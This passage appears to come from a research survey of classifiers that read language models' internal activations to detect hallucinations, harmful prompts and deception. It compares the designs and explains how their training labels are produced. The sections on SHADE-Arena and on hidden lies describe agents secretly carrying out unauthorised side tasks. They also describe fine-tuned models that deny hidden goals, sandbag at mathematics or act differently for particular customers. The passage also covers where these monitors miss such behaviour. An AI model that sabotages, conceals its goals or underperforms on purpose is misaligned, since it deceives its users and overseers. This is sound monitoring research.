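| One layer, pooled tokens | 0.881 | 0.865 | 0.891 | 0.831 |

The one-layer classifier ties with ACT-ViT in one case and beats it by 0.027 to 0.037 in the other three. Joint training makes ACT-ViT worse in all four cases, by 0.022 to 0.051, the reverse of the original finding. The benefit of joint training may therefore depend on which datasets and models the training data combines.

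The comparison probably understates what ACT-ViT can do. Sharma and colleagues tested it against their own method using one fixed configuration, whereas Bar-Shalom and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings for each model and dataset. Sharma and colleagues also pooled the tokens to 20 positions, though keeping 100 closes only part of the gap for Qwen. The one-layer result is for the best layer, and it would be too high if they picked that layer by its test score.

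These datasets are also small, with 817 and 440 questions and ten responses to each. On TriviaQA, which has almost 10,000 questions, ACT-ViT beat Sharma and colleagues' main method, which reads nine layers, by 0.011 for Qwen and 0.031 for Llama. A classifier with over a million parameters may need more examples than the two small datasets provide.

The one-layer classifier isn't linear either, and the choice of classifier matters a lot. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the random forest in their nine-layer method with logistic regression, the method's TruthfulQA score for Llama fell from 0.892 to 0.794. But with only 64 features from one layer of Qwen, logistic regression reached 0.879 on TruthfulQA and 0.890 on TyDiQA-GP at the best layers. Those scores come from a separate cross-validation, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

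Unlike an image-like design, Sharma and colleagues' summaries discard the order of the tokens. To test whether keeping order helps, they also split each response into two, four or eight consecutive sections and summarised each section separately. In the four cases above, this never raised AUROC by more than 0.004, and using eight sections often lowered it. For short answers, it may be enough to detect a strong signal anywhere in the response, without recording its position.

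## What other structures can a classifier impose on the grid?

ACT-ViT processes the grid as an image, but a classifier can also summarise the tokens before the layers, alternate between the two axes, or compress the grid without labels. These designs often beat a linear probe, by a wide margin on one very large model. It is less clear that they benefit from reading many layers. In the experiment that comes closest to isolating this effect, reading nine layers worked about as well as reading one.

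### Summarising the tokens first

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, classify users' prompts in two stages. They first combine the hidden states of all the tokens within each layer into one summary vector. They then combine the layers' summaries into a single vector, which a linear classifier scores. Their main monitored model, Llama-3.2-3B, has 28 layers and 3,072 features per hidden state. They treat the embeddings as a 29th layer, so a 100-token prompt starts as 2,900 vectors, which are reduced to 29 summaries and then to one vector.

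They tried three ways of combining vectors, each time using the same one in both stages. Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each feature. Its two stages are equivalent to pooling the whole grid at once, because the mean of the layers' means is the mean of the grid, and the same is true of the maximum. With the mean, the classifier is a linear probe on the average hidden state, with about 3,000 parameters.

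The scoring gate learns a weight for each vector. For vectors x(1), x(2) and so on, it computes

s(i) = tanh(w·x(i)), a(i) = e^(s(i)) / Σ e^(s(j)), summary = Σ a(i) x(i)

with a separate w for the tokens of each layer and another for the layers. This takes about 0.1 million parameters. It looks like attention pooling, but the tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no vector can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In a 1,000-token text with a harmful 20-token passage, the passage can get at most

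20 × 7.4 / (20 × 7.4 + 980) = 13%

of the weight. Ordinary attention pooling has no such limit. In the same way, no single layer can get more than 21% of the weight among the 29 summaries. The gate therefore behaves more like an average than like a choice of token or layer. It also applies the same final weights to every layer, which assumes that a direction means the same thing throughout the model.

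The third method is self-attention, which mixes information between the vectors before the classifier pools them. The attention scores have no cap, so every token can put most of its weight on the harmful passage, and the average of the results then reflects that passage. Each layer has its own matrices, which can also translate that layer's features before the second stage combines them with those of other layers. If each module uses vectors of 96 numbers, the 30 modules have 30 × 4 × 3,072 × 96 = 35.4 million parameters, which matches the reported 35 million.

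Meyoyan and Del Corro tested the three methods on ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 prompts labelled for toxic content and jailbreak attempts. The table gives F1 scores, including those for two larger models that use only part of their weights for each token.

| Monitored model | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.735 | 0.805 | 0.845 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.774 | 0.792 | 0.862 |
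| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.732 | 0.809 | 0.838 |

MULI, an earlier classifier that reads only the model's output scores for the first token of its response, gets 0.778. A separate text classifier with 780 million parameters gets 0.822. The ranking is the same on WildGuardMix, a safety dataset of about 89,000 examples, where the scores with Llama-3.2-3B are 0.828, 0.860 and 0.886. WildGuard, a separate model with 7 billion parameters, gets 0.889 on that dataset.

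The differences are larger when the training and test data come from different datasets. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the classifiers on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, with Llama-3.2-3B as the only monitored model.

| Method | Parameters | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 0.003 million | 0.735 | 0.533 | 0.202 |
| Scoring gate | 0.1 million | 0.805 | 0.648 | 0.157 |
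| Self-attention | 35 million | 0.845 | 0.729 | 0.116 |

The largest classifier's score drops the least in transfer, although one might expect it to overfit its training data the most. It also does slightly better than WildGuard, which scores 0.708. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the ranking, because the three methods rank in the same order by area under the precision–recall curve, which needs no threshold. Some of the drop probably comes from the labels, since the two datasets define harmful content differently. The transfer scores also have no measure of variation between training runs.

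None of the baselines applies the same self-attention to a single layer, so these results don't show how much the extra layers contribute. ShieldHead, an earlier classifier that reads only the last layer, scores 0.643 and 0.677 on ToxicChat, but it monitors different models. The self-attention version also has about 350 times as many parameters as the gate and, unlike the gate, can concentrate on a short passage.

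Combining the tokens first also loses some information. Suppose feature A at layer 10 and feature B at layer 20 indicate an attack only when they occur at the same token. Once each layer has a single summary, the classifier can detect that both features occurred in the prompt, but not whether they occurred at the same token.

### Alternating between tokens and layers

The axial probe, by Hollinsworth and colleagues, can make that check because it keeps the layers of each token together. It is a small transformer whose attention runs along one axis of the grid at a time:

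1. Record the hidden states from six layers for every token in the last user turn and the last assistant turn.
2. Shorten each hidden state to 256 numbers with one shared matrix, and add a learned vector that marks its layer.
3. Within each layer, let every token take in information from earlier tokens.
4. At each token, let the layers take in information from one another, in both directions.
5. Run steps 3 and 4 four times with different weights, with a small feed-forward network after each step.
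6. Compute the score from an extra classification vector, which sits alongside the six layers and does the same job as the one in CLAP.

Information can still move from any position to any later token at any layer. For example, it can go from layer 10 at token 5 to layer 20 at token 30 by first moving along layer 10 to token 30 and then crossing to layer 20.

This takes far fewer comparisons than full attention. On a grid of 32 layers and 100 tokens, full attention compares every position with every other, which makes 3,200² ≈ 10.2 million pairs. Axial attention needs

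32 × 100² + 100 × 32² = 422,400

pairs, or about 0.42 million, which is 24 times fewer. (Both counts ignore the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones.) Two-stage self-attention would need about 0.32 million, because it compares the layers once per text instead of once per token.

For L layers and N tokens, axial attention reduces the number of pairs by a factor of LN/(L + N), which is always less than L. With six layers, the reduction is therefore less than sixfold, however long the text is. The computation still grows with the square of the number of tokens.

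### A probe based on covariance

Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a simpler probe, called early-fusion covariance, that reads the same positions. They adapted it from an unpublished design by Goodfire, an interpretability company. At each token, the probe joins the six layers' hidden states end to end and reduces the result to 64 numbers. It then averages each number over the tokens and computes the covariance, which measures how much each pair of numbers rises and falls together.

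The covariance can differ between texts that have the same average. Suppose each token has two features, and one text has tokens with the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so a mean-pooled linear probe gives them the same score. But the covariance between the two features is +1 in the first text and −1 in the second.

With 64 features, the covariance is a 64 × 64 matrix. The probe smooths it and takes its matrix square root S, which keeps a few large values from dominating. It then computes 256 numbers of the form a·(S b), where a and b are learned vectors, and passes them to a linear classifier along with the 64 averages. Token order does not affect the result, and computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

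### The FIBS training data

Both probes were trained on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. Hollinsworth and colleagues built it for detecting statements that the model believes to be false. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an extra question added at the end. In one group, an assistant has given either a truthful or a deceptive answer, and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate. The assistant replies "Yes" or "No". The probe has to classify this last reply, so an assistant that lied and then admits it counts as honest.

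The two baselines are an ensemble of linear probes and an ensemble of small nonlinear networks, with one probe for each of the six layers. They read only the last token of the reply. On new examples from FIBS, with Qwen3.5-397B as the monitored model, the axial probe has an AUROC of 0.998 and the covariance probe 0.997. The separate linear probes average 0.925 and the nonlinear ones 0.956.

Those baselines may be weaker than they need to be. The averages are for individual layers rather than the ensembles, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the linear probes kept improving up to the highest learning rate they tried, which suggests that a wider search would have helped.

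### Does the axial probe detect sabotage?

The main test uses SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent carries out an ordinary task for a user. In half of the episodes, the agent also has instructions to complete a hidden side task, such as making an unauthorised payment. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran 700 episodes across 14 scenarios for each of nine monitored models.

After each step, they appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and ran the probe twice, once with the answer "No." and once with "Yes." The difference between the two scores is the step's suspicion score. The probes read only the hidden states of this question and its answer, so evidence from the agent's actions can reach them only through the monitored model's attention. The test therefore doesn't show whether the axial probe can find a short piece of evidence in a long text.

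On all the larger models except Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, the AUROCs of the four probes are within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the axial and covariance probes score 0.98, the nonlinear ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89. The probes differ much more at a strict threshold. The table gives the percentage of sabotage steps that each probe flags at a false positive rate of 1%, for Kimi K3 and for Nvidia's three Nemotron-3 models, from smallest to largest.

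| Monitored model | Linear ensemble | Nonlinear ensemble | Axial | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 38.6 | 32.9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 29.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 |

The axial probe flags almost four times as many sabotage steps as the linear ensemble on Kimi K3, but only about two thirds as many on Nemotron-3 Ultra. On Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe flags 50% of sabotage steps and the covariance probe flags 73%, so the more flexible design isn't always better.

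These percentages are only a rough measure of how much sabotage each probe catches. A language model identified the first step towards the side task, and every step after it counts as sabotage, even if the agent has gone back to its ordinary work. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test data, which an operator couldn't do in advance.

The cause of the large gap on Kimi K3 is unclear. The nonlinear ensemble had poorly chosen training settings for this model, which may explain part of its deficit. Kimi K3 also keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in its context, while the other models drop it by default. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning for the Nemotron models, the axial and covariance probes still didn't outperform the ensembles. Parameter count doesn't explain the gap either, since the nonlinear ensemble has 11.0 million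 parameters on Kimi K3, compared with 8.1 million for the axial probe and 5.5 million for the covariance probe.

The advantage could come from reading several tokens or from combining the layers at each token. The experiment doesn't show which, because none of the four probes uses attention along only one axis. An axial probe without step 4 would show what the layers add, and one that read only the last token would show what the tokens add.

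Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probes with language models that read the agent's actions and gave each step a suspicion score. On BashArena, a second collection of agent tasks, they used a more specific question about hidden side tasks, because the general one caused false alarms in long episodes. The table compares the covariance probe with the best of three text monitors on the same steps, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

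| Monitored model | Covariance probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 76% |

The covariance probe also achieved the paper's headline AUROC of 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest text monitor in that comparison scored 0.976, so the probe's advantage is mostly at strict thresholds.

### Lies that the text doesn't reveal

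A text monitor can't detect a lie if an honest model would have written the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on such lies with eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes have to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its honest denial of a goal it doesn't have.

Across the eight models, the axial probe's AUROC ranges from 0.63, for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, to 0.997, with a median of 0.908. But a method with no probe reaches 0.913. It asks the model whether it told the truth and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

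The model with the highest score promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. The probe flags 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers as false, compared with 2% of its denials to free users, so an auditor who tested only the free version would miss the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona doesn't "believe" it has the goal.

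The probe's architecture hardly matters for detecting another kind of hidden lie, the false answers that models developed in China sometimes give to politically sensitive questions. All four probes detect these with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.

### Compressing the grid without labels

The classifiers above use labels to learn which parts of the grid matter. LOTUS, which Sharma and colleagues tested against ACT-ViT, first learns to compress the hidden states using unlabelled responses. It needs labels only to train the final classifier, a random forest.

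LOTUS begins with the same token summaries as Sharma and colleagues' one-layer classifier, but computes them at each of nine layers. One of them is the highest value of each feature over all tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a matrix X with nine rows, one per layer, and 4,096 columns, one per feature. LOTUS then computes

G = Uᵀ X V

where U has five columns, each a set of weights for the nine layers, and V has 64 columns, each a set of weights for the 4,096 features. The result G has 5 × 64 = 320 numbers instead of 36,864. Statisticians call this a Tucker decomposition. To fit it, LOTUS looks for the U and V that keep as much as possible of the total squared size of the training matrices.

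A small example has three layers and two features:

| Layer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |

Suppose U has one column, (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), and V has one column, (0.6, 0.8). Weighting the features reduces the rows to 5, 10 and 10, and weighting the layers reduces these to 5/3 + 20/3 + 20/3 = 15. This one number, together with U and V, is enough to recover the whole table. For example, layer 2's first feature is 15 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 6.

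The compression works here because all three rows follow the same pattern. If another response had the rows (6, 8), (−3, −4) and (0, 0), the same weights would give the classifier 10/3 − 10/3 + 0 = 0. A second set of layer weights could preserve that difference between layers.

LOTUS compresses the percentile summaries in the same way, which brings the total to 896 numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the U and V matrices together hold 1.31 million weights. Principal component analysis (PCA), which treats each summary matrix as one long vector, would need 52.2 million weights to produce the same number of outputs.

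The directions in which hidden states vary most aren't necessarily those that separate right answers from wrong ones. On one dataset, the 64 directions with the most variation at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B accounted for about 65% of the variation among correct answers and 54% among wrong ones, so keeping only those directions discards much of the variation. They still work better than randomly chosen directions, which lowered AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052.

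### How LOTUS compares with ACT-ViT and with one layer

Sharma and colleagues tested LOTUS and ACT-ViT on the same responses, training a separate classifier for each model and dataset. NQ-Open is a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B, ACT-ViT / LOTUS | Llama-3.1-8B, ACT-ViT / LOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.791 / 0.793 | 0.830 / 0.854 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.854 / 0.878 | 0.891 / 0.892 |
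| TriviaQA | 0.928 / 0.917 | 0.878 / 0.847 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 0.828 / 0.879 | 0.794 / 0.825 |

LOTUS scores higher than ACT-ViT in six of the eight cases, and its average lead over all eight is 0.011. Two of those six are effectively ties. On NQ-Open with Qwen, the standard deviation over five runs is more than 0.05 for both methods, so the gap of 0.002 is too small to be meaningful. ACT-ViT scores higher in both cases on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset.

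LOTUS's advantage doesn't seem to come from its nine layers. When Sharma and colleagues applied PCA to the best single layer and used the same classifier, AUROC changed by −0.013 to +0.006 across four cases. LOTUS was ahead by only 0.001 on average.

Using one set of layer weights instead of five gives a similar result. LOTUS then replaces each summary with a single weighted average over the layers, and its output shrinks from 896 numbers to 192. AUROC rose by 0.003 in one case and fell by 0.002 to 0.012 in the other three. If different layers held very different evidence, a single average should have lowered AUROC more.

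The choice of layers still matters when a classifier reads nine of them. LOTUS reads layers 15 to 23 in both models, counting from zero, which suits Qwen but not Llama. On TruthfulQA, reading layers 3 to 11 of Llama instead raises AUROC from 0.894 to 0.916, while LOTUS's lead over ACT-ViT in that case is only 0.001.

### Does compression reduce the need for labels?

A classifier with fewer weights should need fewer labelled examples. To test this, Sharma and colleagues reduced the number of training questions and compared LOTUS with PCA, but not with ACT-ViT. The table gives LOTUS's AUROC and its average advantage over PCA.

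| Share of training questions | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, TyDiQA-GP | Average lead over PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.771 | 0.741 | 0.816 | 0.685 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.795 | 0.738 | 0.027 |
| 25% | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.774 | 0.012 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.875 | 0.798 | 0.012 |
| 100% | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.825 | 0.003 |

LOTUS loses less than 0.03 when trained on half of the questions, but its lead over PCA varies. With 10% of the questions, it is 0.051 ahead on TyDiQA-GP with Qwen and slightly behind on TruthfulQA with the same model. These training sets are very small, with at most about 61 questions for TruthfulQA.

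The test also leaves out what should be LOTUS's main strength, which is that it can fit its compression without labels. Sharma and colleagues refitted the compression on each reduced set, so LOTUS had fewer responses to fit it on as well as fewer labels. An operator usually has plenty of unlabelled responses and could fit the compression on all of them, then train the classifier on a few labelled ones.

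### Linking tokens through attention

CHARM, a detector from the group that built ACT-ViT, uses the monitored model's attention to decide which tokens to connect (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*). It turns each text into a graph whose nodes are tokens. It links two tokens if the attention between them exceeds a threshold in any attention head in any layer, and labels the link with the attention scores from all layers. Each node holds the token's attention to itself and, optionally, its hidden state from one layer. A neural network repeatedly updates each token's vector using the tokens it is linked to, and produces a score for each token or for the whole response. CHARM can reproduce some earlier detectors, including one that compares a model's attention to the prompt with its attention to its own answer. Frasca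 and colleagues report that adding hidden states to the attention scores may improve the detection of errors that don't depend on a supplied text. CHARM relies mainly on attention scores, which most activation classifiers don't record.

### What each design assumes

| Design | What it combines first | How it treats different layers | Token order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage aggregation | Tokens | Separate token summary for each layer | Ignored |
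| Axial probe | Alternates between tokens and layers | Same matrix, plus a marker for each layer | Kept |
| Covariance probe | Layers | Separate weights for each layer | Ignored |
| LOTUS | Tokens | Same feature directions for every layer | Ignored |
| CHARM | Layers, for each pair of tokens | Separate attention scores for each layer | Partly kept |
| ACT-ViT | Neighbouring layers | Same matrix, plus position encodings | Kept |

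Keeping the order of the tokens has helped little so far. The covariance probe ignores order, yet it flagged more sabotage than the axial probe on Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and matched it on Nemotron-3 Ultra. This is possibly because the hidden states already reflect word order, since the monitored model computed each one from the tokens before it.

Using the same directions for every layer also seems to do little harm when the layers are close together. LOTUS does this over nine consecutive layers, where the residual stream changes gradually. Sharing directions is riskier for the scoring gate, which applies one set of final weights to everything from the embeddings to the last layer.

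ACT-ViT and the axial and covariance probes can detect whether features from different layers occurred at the same token, but LOTUS and two-stage aggregation can't. LOTUS still usually did at least as well as ACT-ViT on short factual answers. Matching features by token may help little there, because an answer of at most 64 tokens often contains only one claim to check. Matching could matter more in a long agent transcript, which contains many separate actions, but the SHADE-Arena probes don't test this because they read only a question and a one-word reply.

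## How are these classifiers trained, and where do the labels come from?

Training one of these classifiers takes minutes, but producing good labels takes much longer, and each labelling method produces its own kind of error. In a large experiment on deception probes, the instructions used to create the training examples affected performance far more than the layer or tokens the probe read.

### The steps in order

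For a classifier such as ACT-ViT, the process runs as follows:

1. Collect prompts, such as 10,000 trivia questions.
2. Obtain a response to each prompt, usually from the monitored model.
3. Label each response as correct or wrong.
4. Run the monitored model over each prompt and response, and record its hidden states.
5. Store them. Pooling 32 layers into eight groups first cuts the storage for 10,000 responses of 100 tokens from about 260 gigabytes to 65.
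6. Set aside some examples for validation. Bar-Shalom and colleagues set aside 2,000, which leaves 8,000 for training.
7. Train the classifier with several settings and keep the version with the highest AUROC on the validation data.
8. Choose a threshold, for example one that flags 1% of the correct validation answers.

The last step needs more data than it seems to. If the validation set has 1,000 correct answers, a false positive rate of 1% is based on only ten wrongly flagged answers, and a rate of 0.1% on only one.

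Bar-Shalom and colleagues used a single graphics processor. Training ACT-ViT on one dataset took 10 to 27 minutes, and fitting the linear probes took 2 to 6 minutes.

### What the labels record

| Source of the label | What it records | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Matching to a reference answer | Whether the response uses the expected words | Rejects a correct answer in other words |
| Judgement by another model | Whether a second model accepts the response | Rejects true but obscure details |
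| Copying a guard model | Whether an existing safety classifier flags the text | Repeats what the guard misses |
| Instructing a model to lie | Which instruction the model received | Counts role play as deception |

Bar-Shalom and colleagues label each response by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer. Other researchers often use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and treat a response as wrong if its F1 score is below 0.3. If the reference is "Hartford" and the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", precision is 1/6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.29 and the correct answer counts as wrong. If the reference is "12 March 1901" and the model writes "12 March 1910", F1 is 0.67 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

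*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares the ROUGE-L rule and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, with three human annotators on 200 answers from Mistral-7B. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both are probably more accurate on ordinary data.

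ROUGE-L also penalises long answers, so a detector can score well just by responding to length. One simple detector, which needs no training, uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer's words are under the model's own predictions. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when the judge's labels replaced those from ROUGE-L, but for Llama-3.1-8B it hardly changed. A trained classifier could learn to rely on length more easily because it learns from the labels directly.

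Judges also need a rule for refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, while *CHORD* (2026), which describes another hallucination detector, groups it with correct answers. Classifiers trained under these two rules learn to treat such answers in opposite ways, so their scores aren't comparable.

### How accurate are a judge model's labels?

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in long responses and label each one as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. Obeso and colleagues also planted errors in 100 paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

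If 200 of 1,000 entities were false, then at these rates Claude would flag 161 of them and 126 of the true ones, so 44% of its "false" labels would be wrong.

Mistakes in the test labels also limit how well a classifier can appear to do. If they are unrelated to the classifier's scores, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

where a is the share of entities labelled false that really are false, and b is the share of entities labelled true that are actually false. If half of all entities are false, a is 0.84 and b is 0.19, so even a perfect classifier would measure only 0.82. No other share of false entities gives a noticeably higher limit.

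Yet the linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.87 against labels of this kind. Either Claude labels real responses more accurately than it labels the planted errors, or the probe learned to reproduce some of Claude's mistakes. The second is plausible because Obeso and colleagues treat an entity as false when the search finds too little information about it. A probe that responds to obscurity would match those labels even when the detail is true.

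*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that noisy training labels made supervised detectors worse. It also found that test labels produced by language models made detectors based on language models look better than they were.

The same problem arises when a probe copies a guard model, a text classifier that flags harmful content. An operator can easily run a guard over millions of texts and use its outputs as labels. But training then penalises the probe for catching attacks that the guard missed. If the guard also labels the test data, a perfect score only means that the probe matches the guard's labels, so the operator still needs some test cases that people have checked.

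Human labels contain mistakes too. *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) used human labels that mark the false parts of image descriptions. A large judge model's average correlation with the labels was 0.287 on validation data and 0.355 on a separately prepared test set. Schwartz thinks that noise in the validation labels is the most likely reason for the lower validation figure.

### Labels from an instruction to lie

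To train a deception probe, researchers can tell a model to lie and use the instruction as the label. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a version of this method in which the model writes nothing. They insert a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal" as the model's response twice, once after a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be honest and once after one to be deceptive. A linear probe then learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement.

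The training data excludes the response's last five tokens, so the probe mostly reads text such as "The blue whale is the", without the word that makes the statement true or false. This prevents the probe from simply learning to recognise false statements.

The labels always match the instruction the model was given, but a response labelled "deceptive" may contain no lie. The probe can therefore learn something broader than deception, such as role-playing. With the standard prompts, it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson.

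### Labelling a response or its tokens

ACT-ViT and CLAP learn from one label per response. If a 100-token response contains one wrong date that takes up three tokens, the label "wrong" doesn't indicate which three. The classifier has to learn this from many responses, and other features that correlate with wrong responses, such as length or topic, can also predict the label.

The pooling method determines which token scores training adjusts. Suppose only three tokens in a 100-token response are problematic. With mean pooling, training adjusts all 100 scores equally, including those of the 97 tokens that are fine. With max pooling, it adjusts only the highest score, which may belong to the wrong token early in training. Attention pooling falls between the two, but it has to learn its token weights from the same response labels.

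Token labels remove most of this guesswork. Obeso and colleagues give every token in a false entity the label 1 and all other tokens the label 0. Even this is too coarse for a phrase like "born in 2002", where perhaps only "02" is wrong. They therefore combine two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of token losses) + ω × (sum of entity losses)

The entity loss is the cross-entropy between the entity's label and the highest probability that the probe gives any of its tokens. Suppose a false entity has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Its token losses add up to 4.7, but its entity loss is only 0.1 because only the highest probability counts. If the entity were true, its entity loss would be 2.3. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token's label and later concentrates on the most informative tokens. Tokens inside entities also count ten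 times as much as other tokens, which greatly outnumber them.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, train a small nonlinear network on the same kind of labels, with a loss that also discourages high scores on too many tokens. On long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, they report an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. Their accuracy figures match their AUROCs to four decimal places, which suggests a mistake in at least one of them. At a false positive rate of 10%, recall rises only from 0.689 to 0.702.

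Token labels take a lot of work to produce because a person or an automated system has to check every entity. They also work poorly for some errors. If a response names a real person and a real city but wrongly claims that the person was born there, neither name is false on its own. Short trivia answers are easier to label, but probes trained only on them scored about 0.10 lower on long responses than probes trained on long responses. Obeso and colleagues don't compare token labels with response labels on the same texts, so it is unclear how much token labels help.

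### Text the model wrote and text it only read

In step 2, researchers can have the monitored model write the responses or give it text from elsewhere. Azaria and Mitchell's statements about cities and animals came from elsewhere, as did the inserted facts in Natarajan and colleagues' training data.

A transformer's hidden states depend only on the tokens it processes, so generating a response and reading it back after the same prompt produce the same hidden states, apart from rounding. However, a model's own responses consist of words to which it assigned fairly high probability, while text given to it may contain statements that it would almost never generate. A probe trained on given text could learn to detect the low probability that the model assigns to a false statement. That signal may be weak or absent when the model makes its own mistakes, because it assigned those words a fairly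 high probability.

For detecting factual errors, it seems to matter only a little which model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and had each model read the others' responses. A probe's AUROC on these responses was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on responses from the model it was trained on. Training the probes also fine-tuned the underlying models, so the result may not carry over exactly to a model with fixed weights. Reading another model's text requires an extra run through the probe's model, which removes much of the compute saving that probes offer.

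Schwartz uses only given text. His classifier reads the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model as that model processes image descriptions written by other models. Combined with the large judge, the classifier placed sixth of 28 teams in English. The model it reads can compare the description with the image, but its hidden states can't show whether the model that wrote the description was uncertain.

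Training on text written by the monitored model may help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with the monitored model's own reasoning in part of the training data raised their average score over three runs from 0.244 to 0.274. These systems aren't classifiers, so this is only indirect evidence.

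For deception, whether the model wrote the text itself could matter more, because a model that reads an inserted lie hasn't chosen to tell it. Natarajan and colleagues trained on inserted facts and tested on responses that the model wrote. The standard probe's AUROC averaged only 0.689 over ten datasets. But the test scenarios also differed from the training facts, so we can't tell how much of the low score came from training on text the model didn't write.

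### Why a flattened tensor overfits

A linear layer on ACT-ViT's flattened 8 × 100 × 4,096 input needs about 3.3 million weights per output, or about 410 for each of the 8,000 training examples.

With 3.3 million weights and 8,000 training examples, the layer could fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly. Each example sets one condition on the weights, and a system with far more unknowns than conditions almost always has a solution. A perfect training score would therefore be no evidence that the layer had learned anything about wrong answers.

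A linear probe on one position can also memorise random labels. With 4,097 parameters, it can separate 8,194 randomly labelled points about half the time, as long as the points have no special arrangement, so it could usually memorise 8,000 random labels. However, it has far fewer ways to do so than a larger classifier.

| Classifier | Learned weights | Weights per training example |
|---|---|---|
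| Linear layer on the flattened tensor, 128 outputs | 419 million | 52,000 |
| Linear layer on the flattened tensor, one output | 3.3 million | 410 |
| ACT-ViT with three transformer layers | about 1.3 million | about 160 |
| Shared adapter to 128 features, then a linear layer with one output | 627,000 | 78 |
| One weight vector shared by all positions | 4,096 | 0.5 |

The adapter uses the same weights at all 800 positions, so a pattern it learns at one token works at every other token. A layer that reads the flattened tensor has to learn the pattern separately at each position. Pooling the layers also helps, because without it the flattened tensor would need 13.1 million weights per output.

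ACT-ViT still has far more weights than examples, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues also regularise it to make memorising the training data harder. They use weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, and dropout, which sets a random 30% of the values inside the network to zero at each step so that the classifier can't depend on a few of them. For the linear probes, they try five strengths of a penalty on large weights. Regularisation alone was not enough for ACT-MLP, which reads the flattened tensor. It had the same dropout and weight decay but still usually lost to a linear probe.

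### The prompt mattered more than the layer

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 linear deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of system prompts, the set of facts, the layer (20, 25 or 31) and the rule for choosing which response tokens to average. They then calculated how much of the variance in the probes' AUROCs each choice explained, and repeated the experiment on a larger model.

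| Training choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options tested. Three layers and five token rules leave little room for variation, while the prompts covered many kinds of deception. Some prompts were controls for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking. If the experiment included them, they would have increased the prompts' share.

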